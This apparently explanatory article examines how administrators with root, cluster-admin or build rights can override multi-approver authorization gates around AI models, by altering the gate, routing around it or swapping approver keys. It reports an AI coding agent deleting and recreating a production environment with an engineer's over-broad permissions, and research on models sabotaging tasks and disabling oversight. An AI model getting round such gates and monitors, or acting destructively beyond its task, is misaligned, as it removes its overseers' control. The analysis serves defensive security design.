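# Administrators with root access and software authorization gates around AI models

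## What is a software authorization gate, and why can its administrators override it?

A software authorization gate is a program between an AI model and its users that passes a command to the model only if the required approvals are present and valid. An organisation would use one for commands whose effects are hard to undo. It would normally require more than one approval, so that a single careless or bribed employee cannot act alone. Engineers call the number of approvers who must agree the quorum and write it as k of n. A quorum of 3 of 5 means that any three of five named people must approve.

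Gates like this already exist for ordinary computing. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers one called multi-party approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, attempting a protected operation opens a 24-hour session, failing to respond counts as a rejection, and the operation runs automatically once enough approvers agree. AWS requires at least three approvers per team and a threshold of at least two, so a customer can require approval from three of five approvers. In 2026, researchers also published several designs for gates around AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software.

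A gate is a program, and whoever maintains the machine it runs on can usually change the gate. "Administrator" here therefore means anyone, human or AI agent, with enough rights to change the gate, its rules, its keys or its machines, whatever their job title. This includes an intruder who has taken over an account with those rights, because the machine gives the same access to anyone using the account.

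### One command, from request to log

Suppose a company runs a powerful model that answers most requests directly. A few restricted commands, such as switching off the model's safeguards for a session or exporting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), have to go through a gate that requires valid signatures from 3 of 5 approvers.

Each approver has a private key, a secret number that stays on the approver's own device, and a public key that anyone may see. The private key produces a signature on one particular message. With the public key, anyone can confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed a character of the message since. A restricted command then travels like this:

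1. A member of staff sends the command to the gate, which adds a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody can reuse an old approval.
2. The approvers read the full text. Those who agree sign the command, the serial number and the expiry time as one message.
3. The gate checks each signature against its stored list of five public keys.
4. If at least three different approvers have signed, the gate forwards the command to the server that runs the model. Otherwise it refuses.
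5. The gate writes the command, the signatures and the outcome to a log.

The rule at the centre fits on one line. Write m for the message, pk₁ to pk₅ for the public keys and s₁ to s₅ for the signatures, and let V(pk, m, s) equal 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is invalid or missing. The gate forwards the command only if

V(pk₁, m, s₁) + V(pk₂, m, s₂) + … + V(pk₅, m, s₅) ≥ 3.

The five keys, the number 3 and the text m are all data on a disk or in memory, and so is the instruction that forwards the command when the sum is large enough. Anyone who can write to that disk or memory can change them.

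Working systems have more parts than this sketch. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a deployment with a console for operators, a management server that evaluates the rules, a separate service that issues identities to the agents, a relational database that holds an append-only record, and a key-management service that holds signing keys that never leave it. Someone has to install, update and repair each of these parts.

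### Who administers each part

Root is the account on a machine that ordinary permission checks do not restrict. On Linux, the operating system of most servers, programs that run as root bypass all permission checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, root can read and overwrite any file, move data into and out of the memory of other running programs, load new code into the kernel, rewrite firewall and routing rules, set the system clock, and turn off the kernel's auditing. These powers cover nearly everything the 3-of-5 gate depends on. The key list is a file, the sum is in memory while the gate computes it, the expiry time works only if the clock is accurate, and an investigator would look in the audit trail for signs of a change.

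Large services usually run on a cluster, a group of machines that software such as Kubernetes manages as one system. The cluster-admin role has full rights over the interface that controls the cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines it as permission to perform any action on any resource, across all of the cluster's namespaces, which are compartments that keep one team's programs apart from another's. Lesser roles can also grant more power than their names suggest. The "edit" role lets its holder read the secrets in a namespace and run programs there under the identity of any service account, the kind of account that programs use. If the gate shares a namespace with other software, anyone with the edit role for that software can also run programs under the gate's identity. An easy remedy is to give the gate its own namespace and grant few roles in it.

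The owner of the cloud account that rents the machines has control above the level of the cluster. AWS calls this identity the root user. It has complete access to everything in the account and is unrelated to root on a Linux machine. AWS advises customers to use it rarely and to have one group of staff keep the password and another keep the second factor, so that signing in requires a member of each. AWS gives the same advice for the email inbox and phone number that together can recover a lost password. Splitting the sign-in this way doesn't limit what the session can do once the two people have signed in.

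Three other groups also matter but are easier to overlook. Identity administrators run the system staff use to sign in, and they reset passwords and register new devices. Build pipeline maintainers manage the automated process that turns source code into the running program. Key custodians issue, back up and replace cryptographic keys, including the credential that identifies the gate to the model server. In a small company, one team may do all of this.

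### Changing the gate, going around it, posing as an approver

The most obvious way to override a gate is to change it or its rules. This requires permission to write to the gate's files, settings or memory, or to publish its next version. A gate whose threshold has been lowered from 3 to 0 still runs and keeps logs, but it lets everything through. The usual defence is to require approval for changes to the gate as well. AWS does this for its own service. Once an approval team is active, the customer's administrator can only request a change to the threshold or membership, and AWS applies the change after the team approves it. This restrains the administrator because only AWS's own engineers have rights on the machines that run the software. The company in the example runs its gate on its own machines, so no outside party controls changes to it, and root can edit the file containing the rule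 that requires approval.

An administrator can go around the gate without changing it. This requires either root on the model server or a network path to that server and a credential it accepts. The gate's log contains nothing unusual, because nothing passed through the gate.

How easily an administrator can override a gate depends on where its designers put the check. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check AI agents' actions before they take effect, compared four positions. A gateway on the network covers only the traffic that engineers route through it, and misses direct web requests, raw database connections and shell commands. A check inside the agent's own program has the fullest view of what the agent is doing, but a bug or malicious code can call a tool without going through it. A check in the operating system's kernel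 is the hardest to evade, because doing so requires compromising the kernel or running the agent somewhere else. A check inside a vendor's service requires customers to trust that the vendor has connected it to every path. Errico's ranking concerns evasion by the agent, and it means much less for an administrator, because someone with root can routinely load code into the kernel or move a program to another machine.

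To prevent users from bypassing the gate, the model server accepts connections only from the gate, and only the gate holds the credential. *aiAuthZ* (2026) similarly uses a gateway on a separate machine to keep the secrets for the agent's tools, so the agent has no credentials to read or rewrite them. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor, ARM, that is the only proxy between a model and its tools. The paper's argument that every call passes through ARM depends on a deployment model with no other path, but whoever sets up the deployment can add one.

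Posing as approvers is the subtlest override because the gate keeps working as designed. To do this, an administrator needs control over the list of public keys or the identity system. If an administrator can replace three entries in the list with keys they created, the gate will find three valid signatures and forward the command. *Agenra* (2026), a language and checker for AI agents' permissions, describes a similar case in which a compromised directory can supply a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule.

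In February 2026, AWS announced that approvers using its multi-party approval service would have to confirm each vote with a six-digit code (AWS, 2026). AWS emails the code to the approver's registered address, and the approver must enter it within ten minutes. The stated purpose was to stop customers' administrators of the AWS identity service from bypassing approval by impersonating approvers, either by resetting their credentials or by changing the authentication endpoint. The code protects against these administrators only if they cannot read the approvers' email, and in many organisations the same department runs both the identity and email systems.

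If approvers keep their private keys on their own devices, as in the 3-of-5 service, an administrator gains nothing by resetting their passwords. The administrator could still change the key list, so the service should accept changes to it only when a quorum of the existing approvers has signed them. But that check is also software, which an administrator with root access can override.

In the 3-of-5 service the rights line up as follows.

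| Administrator | Changing the gate | Going around it | Posing as approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root on the gate's machine | Yes | Yes, if that machine stores the credential for the model server | Yes, if the key list is on that machine |
| cluster-admin | Yes | Yes, if the model server is in the same cluster or accepts a credential stored there | Yes, if the key list is in the cluster |
| Cloud account owner | Yes | Yes, if the model server is in the same account | Yes, if the key list is in the account |
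| Identity administrator | Only by signing in as another administrator | Only by signing in as another administrator | Not directly, since approvers sign with their own keys; yes in a system where they vote by signing in |
| Build pipeline maintainers | Yes, with the next release | Yes, if they also build the model server's software | Yes, if the key list ships with the release |
| Key custodians | No | Yes, if they hold the gate's credential | Yes, if they keep copies of the approvers' private keys or may replace lost ones |

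### Why sound signatures do not stop an administrator

Even a perfect signature scheme, in which nobody can produce a valid signature without a private key, would hardly change what an administrator can do. Verification produces a yes or a no, and an ordinary instruction such as "if yes, forward" then acts on that answer. The mathematics protects the answer but not the instruction, the list of keys used in the calculation, or the requirement for 3 signatures.

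The server can run the command without the signatures and would compute the same output. An administrator with root access can therefore turn off the signature check, even if the signatures themselves are impossible to forge. Schemes that split a key among the approvers are different, because the machine lacks something it needs to run the command until enough approvers contribute their shares.

Another, smaller gap is that only ordinary code ensures that the text m, which the approvers signed and the gate verified, is what reaches the model. A careful designer would have the model server verify the three signatures again. This would prevent commands from being substituted between the two machines, and an administrator with access only to the gate could no longer send an unapproved one. Someone with root access to the model server could still remove this second check, just as someone with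 root access to the gate's machine could remove the first.

Signatures do protect the evidence of who approved a command. If the approvers' private keys are safe, no administrator can forge proof that three particular people approved it. An approver can't plausibly deny a signature either, and an auditor can check all the signatures years later without trusting the gate. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for signed records of what a human has delegated to an AI agent, records the authorization and leaves enforcement to other systems that can use the record. In its first version, the party that issues the record signs every step with its own key, so a signature proves that the issuer recorded the step, but not that the agent in question took it. Simultaneous approval by a quorum of humans is a planned extension.

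Approval records are also limited evidence when the concern is a command that nobody approved. If an administrator alters or bypasses the gate, the command can run without signatures, so there are no forgeries to find. An auditor will notice it only by comparing the approvals with an independent record of what the model did. Designers often chain their logs by including in each entry a short digest of the one before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. But an administrator who controls the entire log can recompute the chain from the edited entry onward. The defence is to regularly send the latest digest and a copy of the key list to someone outside the administrator's reach. The key list is included because, if an administrator substitutes a key, signatures made with it look valid to anyone who checks the altered list.

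Stolen credentials also make the evidence unreliable. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, modelled the human supervision of an AI system as if it were a computer application and looked for ways to attack it. They point out that everything an attacker does after signing in with an overseer's credentials looks like the overseer's own work, and that anyone who can alter the log files can hide forbidden operations. The three entry points in their model are the login for users, the login for overseers, and the access of the overseers' superiors.

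### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The theory behind this is more than fifty years old. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it commissioned a panel to work out what that would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's reasoning. The panel was concerned about a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who programs the machine to get past its controls. Such a user might add to the operating system, temporarily replace parts of it, or target the file that lists the authorized users. Altering the operating system closely resembles changing the gate, and targeting the user file closely resembles posing as an approver.

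Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it, even for the operating system's own actions. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. Anderson thought the first requirement self-evident, because if someone can alter the mechanism, whether by program or by hand, "its integrity cannot be guaranteed" and nobody can certify the system.

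The 3-of-5 gate does poorly against these requirements. It is not tamper-proof as long as root can write to it. Network rules that administrators maintain determine whether every restricted command passes through it. The program that counts signatures can be small, at a few hundred lines, but the gate also depends on the operating system it runs on, where a fault can defeat it. In 1972 Anderson judged operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more virtually impossible to validate, and today's are far larger.

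A security rule's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the rule to hold. "Trusted" here means that the rule depends on a component, so a component belongs to the base if its failure would break the rule, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. For the 3-of-5 rule, the base includes the gate's code, the key list, the kernel, the cluster management software, the cloud provider's systems, the hardware and the build pipeline. In effect, it also includes every person with the right to change any of these, although a diagram of the software will not show them.

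Anderson's monitor was designed to defend against users, not against the administrators who tell the system what each user is allowed to do. Anderson expected the security kernel, the small protected core that would contain the monitor, to also include the administrative programs for maintaining those authorizations. The people who operate these programs work from inside that core, so a gate can meet all three requirements against its ordinary users and offer no protection from the staff who run it.

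Mathematical proof helps with the third requirement but doesn't remove the difficulty. The core of *Agenra* is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about code, and its functions carry such proofs. These give much better grounds than testing for believing that the core applies its policy correctly, but they don't show that the machine is running the program they describe. The design still assumes that something else prevents modification of the monitor and of the path from the monitor to the tools. It also treats the compiler and the runtime (the software that translates and executes the program) as trusted.

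### Why reading the source code does not settle the matter

One response is to publish the gate's source code so that the approvers or outside experts can confirm that it contains no back door. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), describes a program that shows why this is not enough.

The program was an altered compiler. A compiler translates the source code that people read into the instructions that a machine runs. Thompson's version recognised the source code of the Unix login program and mistranslated it so that the finished program would also accept a password known to Thompson. Thompson conceded that anyone who read the compiler's own source code would quickly spot this. But the compiler also translated its own source code, so Thompson added a second alteration that recognised that code and put both alterations into the resulting compiler. Thompson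 could then remove them from the source code. Every new copy of the compiler and the login program still carried the flaw, even though the source code of both was clean.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He demonstrated it with a compiler, but said that an assembler, a loader or even a processor's microcode would also have worked, and that the flaw is harder to find at lower levels. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, describes the lecture as an early discussion of what engineers now call supply chain security, the problem of trusting everything that goes into a piece of software before it arrives.

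For the 3-of-5 service, this makes the maintainers of the build pipeline full administrators, even if they never log in to the machine where the gate runs. As a defence, a second group can build the gate from the same source code, using tools it obtained separately, and compare the result with the official version bit by bit. If the build process is repeatable and the two sets of tools don't share the same flaw, a maintainer would have to corrupt two pipelines instead of one. Reading the source also helps, because it catches crude back doors. Neither measure establishes that the program now in memory is the one the reviewers approved, because the evidence for that usually comes from the machine itself, and anyone with root access controls what the machine reports.

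### What the 2026 designs for AI agents take on trust

Errico's AARM specification explicitly treats the AI model as untrusted, along with the software that directs the model, users' inputs, retrieved documents and tool results. It trusts the AARM system itself, including its policy engine, as well as the cryptography and key management, policy storage, the process of writing policies, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware. Errico writes, "Compromise of the AARM system undermines all guarantees." The specification partially trusts the tools that the agent calls. It also only partially trusts human approvers, because the system can send them a request but cannot stop someone from deceiving or coercing them.

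Those trusted items correspond closely to the people who administer the 3-of-5 gate. Trusting the operating system means trusting whoever has root on it, and trusting the policy store means trusting whoever may write to it. Errico asks organisations to secure these parts as critical infrastructure and places attacks on the infrastructure outside the specification's scope.

Other designs also defend against the agent but not the administrator, though they describe this less consistently. *Faramesh* (2026), another system for authorizing agents' actions, names three components as its trusted computing base: the part that puts actions into a standard form, the engine that decides on them and the log. It places privileged human operators outside the base, but also lists mitigating privileged misuse as a non-goal. If an operator can rewrite the decision engine, the system's guarantees depend on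 that operator's honesty, so by the usual definition the operator belongs inside the base. The non-goal is the more accurate description. *Causality Laundering* claims all three of Anderson's properties for its ARM monitor, and argues that ARM is tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process from the model, where the agent cannot modify its rules. That is a good argument against tampering by the agent, but on Linux, root can write to the memory of any process.

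These designs are mainly meant to stop a model from acting on hostile instructions hidden in an email or a web page, and for that purpose it is reasonable to assume an honest administrator. The assumption is harder to defend when companies give agents administrative work, such as maintaining servers or repairing a build pipeline, because the untrusted model and the trusted administrator may then be the same program. Ditz and colleagues consider a related case, in which an agent uses badly secured tools to obtain an overseer's credentials and then acts as the overseer.

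Running the gate on a separate machine from the agent gives partial protection. *aiAuthZ* keeps its rules, its users' keys and its secrets on a separate machine, so an agent under hostile influence cannot forge an approval or rewrite its own rules. Root access on the agent's machine gives no rights over the gate, which is an improvement on running both on one machine. But the gate's machine also has a root account, and if the same operations team holds both accounts, it can still override the gate.

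## What have people with privileged access done to controls like these?

The best-documented overrides involved controls that resemble an authorization gate: a company's review of changes to its chatbot, a cryptocurrency wallet that needed several signatures, an intelligence agency's access rules, and an employer's routine for cutting off dismissed staff. Some of the people responsible intended harm, though at least one was apparently trying to help. In the most recent case, an AI agent was using an engineer's access rights.

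### Editing a chatbot's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives its chatbot Grok a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change Grok's answers for every user at once. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could read the prompt, several of them pointed out the new line on X, and xAI removed it.

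Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because the open prompt had exposed the problem. That is a fair defence of xAI's ability to detect a change, but one person had still been able to add an instruction to the prompt used for every user, and the public reviewed it only afterwards.

Three months later, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an unauthorized change directed the version of Grok that replies to posts on X to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that its code review "was circumvented", but it never named the person or explained the method. Grok generated a reply to a user blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer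 about its own company is not evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) includes the same quotation from xAI and adds that the company had reversed the change.

"Circumvented" could mean that someone had permission to publish a prompt without review, or that the review process accepted an approval it should have refused. The fix would be to take that permission away from individuals in the first case, and to check more strictly who the reviewer is in the second. Outsiders cannot judge whether xAI fixed the right problem without knowing which one occurred.

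xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. But in July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update to code upstream of the model, which was live for 16 hours, had made the bot prone to echo users' extremist posts. Nothing in that account points to an unauthorized change, so the incident does not show that the new review failed, but it does count against the monitoring team, whose job was to respond quickly.

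Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice changes, as it did in February, but like publishing source code, it does not prove what the server is running. Making the server load only prompts that a second person has signed is a better defence, at least against staff who do not administer the server.

### Genuine signatures on a misdescribed transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several people signed with keys held on separate hardware devices. The signers prepared and read transactions through a web interface from another company, Safe.

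Safe said the intruders had compromised one of its developers' computers. Sygnia and Verichains, the security firms that investigated for Bybit, found that someone had altered the interface's code so that it misdescribed one particular transaction. Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The signers had read one message but signed a different one. Their signatures were still valid, so every V in the notation of the 3-of-5 gate was 1. Nobody had stolen a private key, and the software counted the signatures correctly.

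The decisive permission in the Bybit case was the ability to change what signers saw on screen. The people who normally held it were not signers and did not work for Bybit. Approvers in the 3-of-5 service also read each command on a screen before signing it, so whoever maintains that screen's software can obtain real approvals for the wrong command. That software belongs in the trusted computing base, even if it runs far from the gate and never handles a key.

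The defence is to have each approver's signing device work out independently what the message would do, display it in readable form, and refuse to sign anything it cannot display. Bybit's devices protected the keys but did not show the signers the transaction in readable form. A gate for an AI model has an advantage because many of its commands are short texts that a person can read directly. The advantage disappears when a command refers to a script or file that the approver has to open with other software.

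Bybit noticed the theft because the money was missing, and announced the loss the same day. It then borrowed and bought enough cryptocurrency to cover its customers' balances. Safe said the programs controlling its wallets were sound, while Bybit's investigators found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. Both statements can be true even though the wallet was emptied.

### Using rights exactly as granted

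Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii for contractors to the US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the time as a system administrator. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden began downloading documents in bulk in the summer of 2012 and had removed about 1.5 million of them by the time he left in May 2013. The NSA's rules limited most employees to material they needed for their work. Administrators had broader access because they have to move and repair files regardless of content, and the committee found that Snowden had used this access to search colleagues' network drives.

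No alarm stopped Edward Snowden from copying NSA documents. The agency learned the extent of the copying only after The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing stories from the documents in June 2013. It then began requiring two people for some administrators' work.

Much of the rest is in dispute. The committee said Snowden had severely damaged national security and that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. His defenders point to a 2020 US appeals court ruling that the bulk collection of phone records he had revealed was unlawful. Snowden denies tricking colleagues into giving up their passwords. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, has called several of the committee's statements false. The 1.5 million figure is the government's estimate of what Snowden took, much more than journalists are known to have received.

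A company that requires 3 of 5 approvals to export a model's weights is exposed in the same way, because someone with root on the model server can copy the files without using the gate. The company could encrypt the stored weights, limit how much data may leave the server, and alert people outside the operations team to large transfers. Encryption helps less while the model is running, because the server needs the weights in usable form.

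Administrators can also use legitimate rights to shut everyone else out. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists Snowden alongside Terry Childs, the principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department. In 2008 Childs refused to give the city the passwords to its fibre-optic network. The network kept running, but for days nobody else could administer it. A gate with a single administrator has the same weakness. The usual remedy is to add a second administrator with independent credentials, but that also adds a person who can alter the gate.

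### Access that outlasted the job

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers convicted of computer crimes in 2015, worked as engineers for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. Opexus dismissed them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after it learned of a conviction, but it had prepared for only one of the dismissals. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account at about 4:50 p.m., and his attempt to connect five minutes later failed, but Muneeb's connection still worked.

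The grand jury charged that Muneeb then blocked other users from one government database, deleted it, and went on to delete about 96 databases in less than an hour. These included investigative files and records of public requests for government documents under the Freedom of Information Act. When the brothers did not know the right database commands, they asked an AI tool, so their lack of skill did little to stop them. Muneeb also asked the tool how to clear the logs afterwards.

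Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Opexus found the brothers had kept administrative access while the company was processing their departure. Two of its main systems failed, and some data was permanently lost. Government staff noticed the outages and contacted Opexus. Several agencies told members of the public that requests filed over a four-day period had disappeared. The evidence also includes a recording of the meeting, which the brothers had left running, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026).

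Both brothers denied wrongdoing when Bloomberg interviewed them in 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on 15 April 2026. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The court had set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

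Accounts of the deletions differ. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the breach in 2025, counted more than 30 deleted databases, about a third of the number in the indictment. The deletions took "several hours" according to the announcement of Sohaib's conviction, but were finished by 5:52 p.m. according to the indictment.

The obvious defence is to withdraw all of a person's access rights before the dismissal meeting, but this is harder if staff share credentials. In an email to government employees after the dismissal, Sohaib alleged that everyone used the same username and password for Opexus's databases. If that was true, a person whose own account was disabled would still have known the shared password. Requiring a second person for deletions would have helped more, as would keeping backups on separately administered systems that neither brother could alter. An hour of leftover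 access would be ample time to lower an authorization gate's threshold or replace its key list.

### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, an AWS system that customers use was down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of press coverage, adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two humans before it pushes changes. This time it had its operator's permissions, which were too broad because of a human error.

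If that account is right, Amazon already had a small quorum rule for the agent, but the agent's inherited rights made the rule irrelevant, so nobody needed to disable it or forge an approval.

Amazon rejected the report's emphasis and attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had enquired about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, although several employees had described one involving another of its AI tools, Amazon Q Developer.

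Gizmodo objected that an AI agent made the mistake, even if a person could have made the same one. The objection has some force, because an agent can carry out a drastic plan before its operator has thought about it. But both sides agree that the role carried more rights than the task required, which is the important fact for someone designing a gate. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which serve customers. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

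Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue in a memo that organisations should treat such agents as insiders. The US government's definition of insider risk covers harm that someone causes unwittingly through authorized access, so an agent can qualify without bad intentions. The memo also collects experiments in which AI models sabotaged tasks, covertly sought access to restricted tools or tried to disable their oversight. They caution that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use, but still call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people.

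Agents differ from human insiders in that an employer can give an agent a new, narrow set of rights for each task and withdraw them when it finishes. Few human engineers would tolerate this. The Kiro incident seems to have happened because someone treated the agent as an extension of the engineer. Pistillo and colleagues identify a gap in the rules. Most of the US policies they reviewed define an insider as a person, so programmes for monitoring insiders may leave agents out. They recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the harm if both measures fail.

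### What studies of insider sabotage can show

The most useful systematic evidence on sabotage by insiders is old. The US Secret Service and CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) reports that 86 percent of the saboteurs had worked in technical jobs, and that 90 percent had received system administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

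Fewer than half of the saboteurs still had authorized access at the time of the incident, and 59 percent were former employees. Most acted after a negative event at work, and most had planned the sabotage. Organisations generally discovered it only when a system behaved oddly or stopped working. The Akhter case, more than twenty years later, fits most of this description.

Newer surveys count a much wider range of events. The Ponemon Institute's *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* attributed 55 percent of insider incidents to negligence or mistakes, 25 percent to malicious insiders, and 20 percent to outsiders who had tricked staff or stolen their credentials. These figures cover employees of every kind, so they are weak evidence about administrators. DTEX, which sells insider-risk management software, sponsored the survey, and every organisation in it had already suffered at least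 one serious insider incident.

Neither source can give a base rate, meaning the chance that a given administrator will sabotage a system in a given year. The 2005 study started from known saboteurs and asked how many had held privileged access. An employer wants to know the reverse, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(sabotage | privileged) = P(privileged | sabotage) × P(sabotage) / P(privileged).

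The study gives only the first term on the right, 0.9. The second term, the share of all employees who commit sabotage, and the third, the share who hold privileged access, can't be determined from a collection of 49 cases.

How much more likely administrators were than other staff to commit sabotage depends on the share of employees who had privileged access, and that figure is missing. If it was 10 percent at the affected organisations, then 90 percent of the sabotage came from a tenth of the staff, and a privileged employee was 81 times as likely as a colleague to commit it. If it was half, as might be the case at a small software company, the ratio falls to 9. Part of the difference would reflect opportunity, since computer sabotage is easier for people who can administer computers.

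The studies also cover only incidents that came to light, and many companies prefer to deal with an insider quietly. Sabotage is usually discovered because something breaks. Someone who lowered a gate's threshold for ten minutes and then restored it would break nothing, so a sample like this would probably miss the kind of override that matters most for a gate. The studies do justify withdrawing access promptly and paying attention to grievances, but a company can't use them to estimate how many of its own administrators to worry about.

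### Rights that an intruder takes

Vetting and careful dismissal do not stop outside intruders. Breaking into a well-defended network used to take a skilled team, which limited the number of people who could acquire an administrator's rights this way. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how much of such an attack AI models can carry out unaided on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's ranges, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network.

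By December, two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the April network, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

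The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company that monitors the machines running its authorization gate would be a harder target, though the test did not measure how much harder.

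## Can policy-as-code admission control bind a cluster administrator?

The Akhter brothers and the Kiro agent did their damage with permissions that a computer had correctly recognised as theirs. Kubernetes, the most common system for running clusters, can reject a change because of what it contains, even when the account has permission to make it. Companies write the rules for this check as machine-readable files, a practice known as policy-as-code. One such rule could stop people from replacing the 3-of-5 gate with an altered copy, but whether it also restrains someone with the cluster-admin role depends on where the company keeps the rule.

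### How Kubernetes handles a change

People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to its API server, the program that provides the cluster's interface. According to the Kubernetes guide to controlling access, each request goes through four stages:

1. Authentication: the server works out which user or service account sent the request, usually from a certificate or a token.
2. Authorization: the server checks whether that account may perform this action on this kind of object.
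3. Admission: a series of admission controllers examine the content of the request, and each may alter or reject it.
4. Storage: the server writes the result to the cluster's datastore, and other parts of the control plane carry it out.

The second and third stages combine their checks in opposite ways. A cluster can have several authorization modules, and a yes from any one of them is enough. In admission, a single no is enough to stop the request. Write A₁ to Aₘ for the answers of the authorization modules and P₁ to Pₙ for those of the admission controllers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The server stores an authenticated request only if

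max(A₁, …, Aₘ) × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ = 1.

The cluster-admin role sets the first factor to 1 for every request but doesn't change the others. A rule against unsigned programs therefore blocks a cluster-admin's unsigned program just as it blocks a developer's, unless the cluster-admin first changes or removes the rule.

Admission control has two gaps that matter for a gate. Requests that only read data bypass it, according to the Kubernetes overview of admission controllers, so no admission rule can stop an account with read permission from copying a stored credential. Admission control also checks requests, not running programs, so an unauthorized program that started before a rule took effect keeps running.

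### The policy tools

A company can add its own admission rules in two ways. One is a webhook, in which the API server sends each matching request to a separate program and waits for its decision. The two best-known policy tools, OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno, typically work this way, according to the tutorial site DevOpsCube. Gatekeeper uses the rule language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, while Kyverno rules use the same format as other Kubernetes objects. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* lists typical uses, such as setting a security baseline where the built-in controls are too limited, or requiring every program to have proper labels and resource limits.

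The other way is ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which runs inside the API server and needs no separate program. It was experimental in version 1.26 and became stable in 1.30. A policy object contains the rule, written in CEL, a small language from Google. A second object, the binding, determines where the rule applies and whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or just an entry in the audit log. A policy without a binding has no effect. The Kubernetes project recommends built-in policies over webhooks where they are expressive enough.

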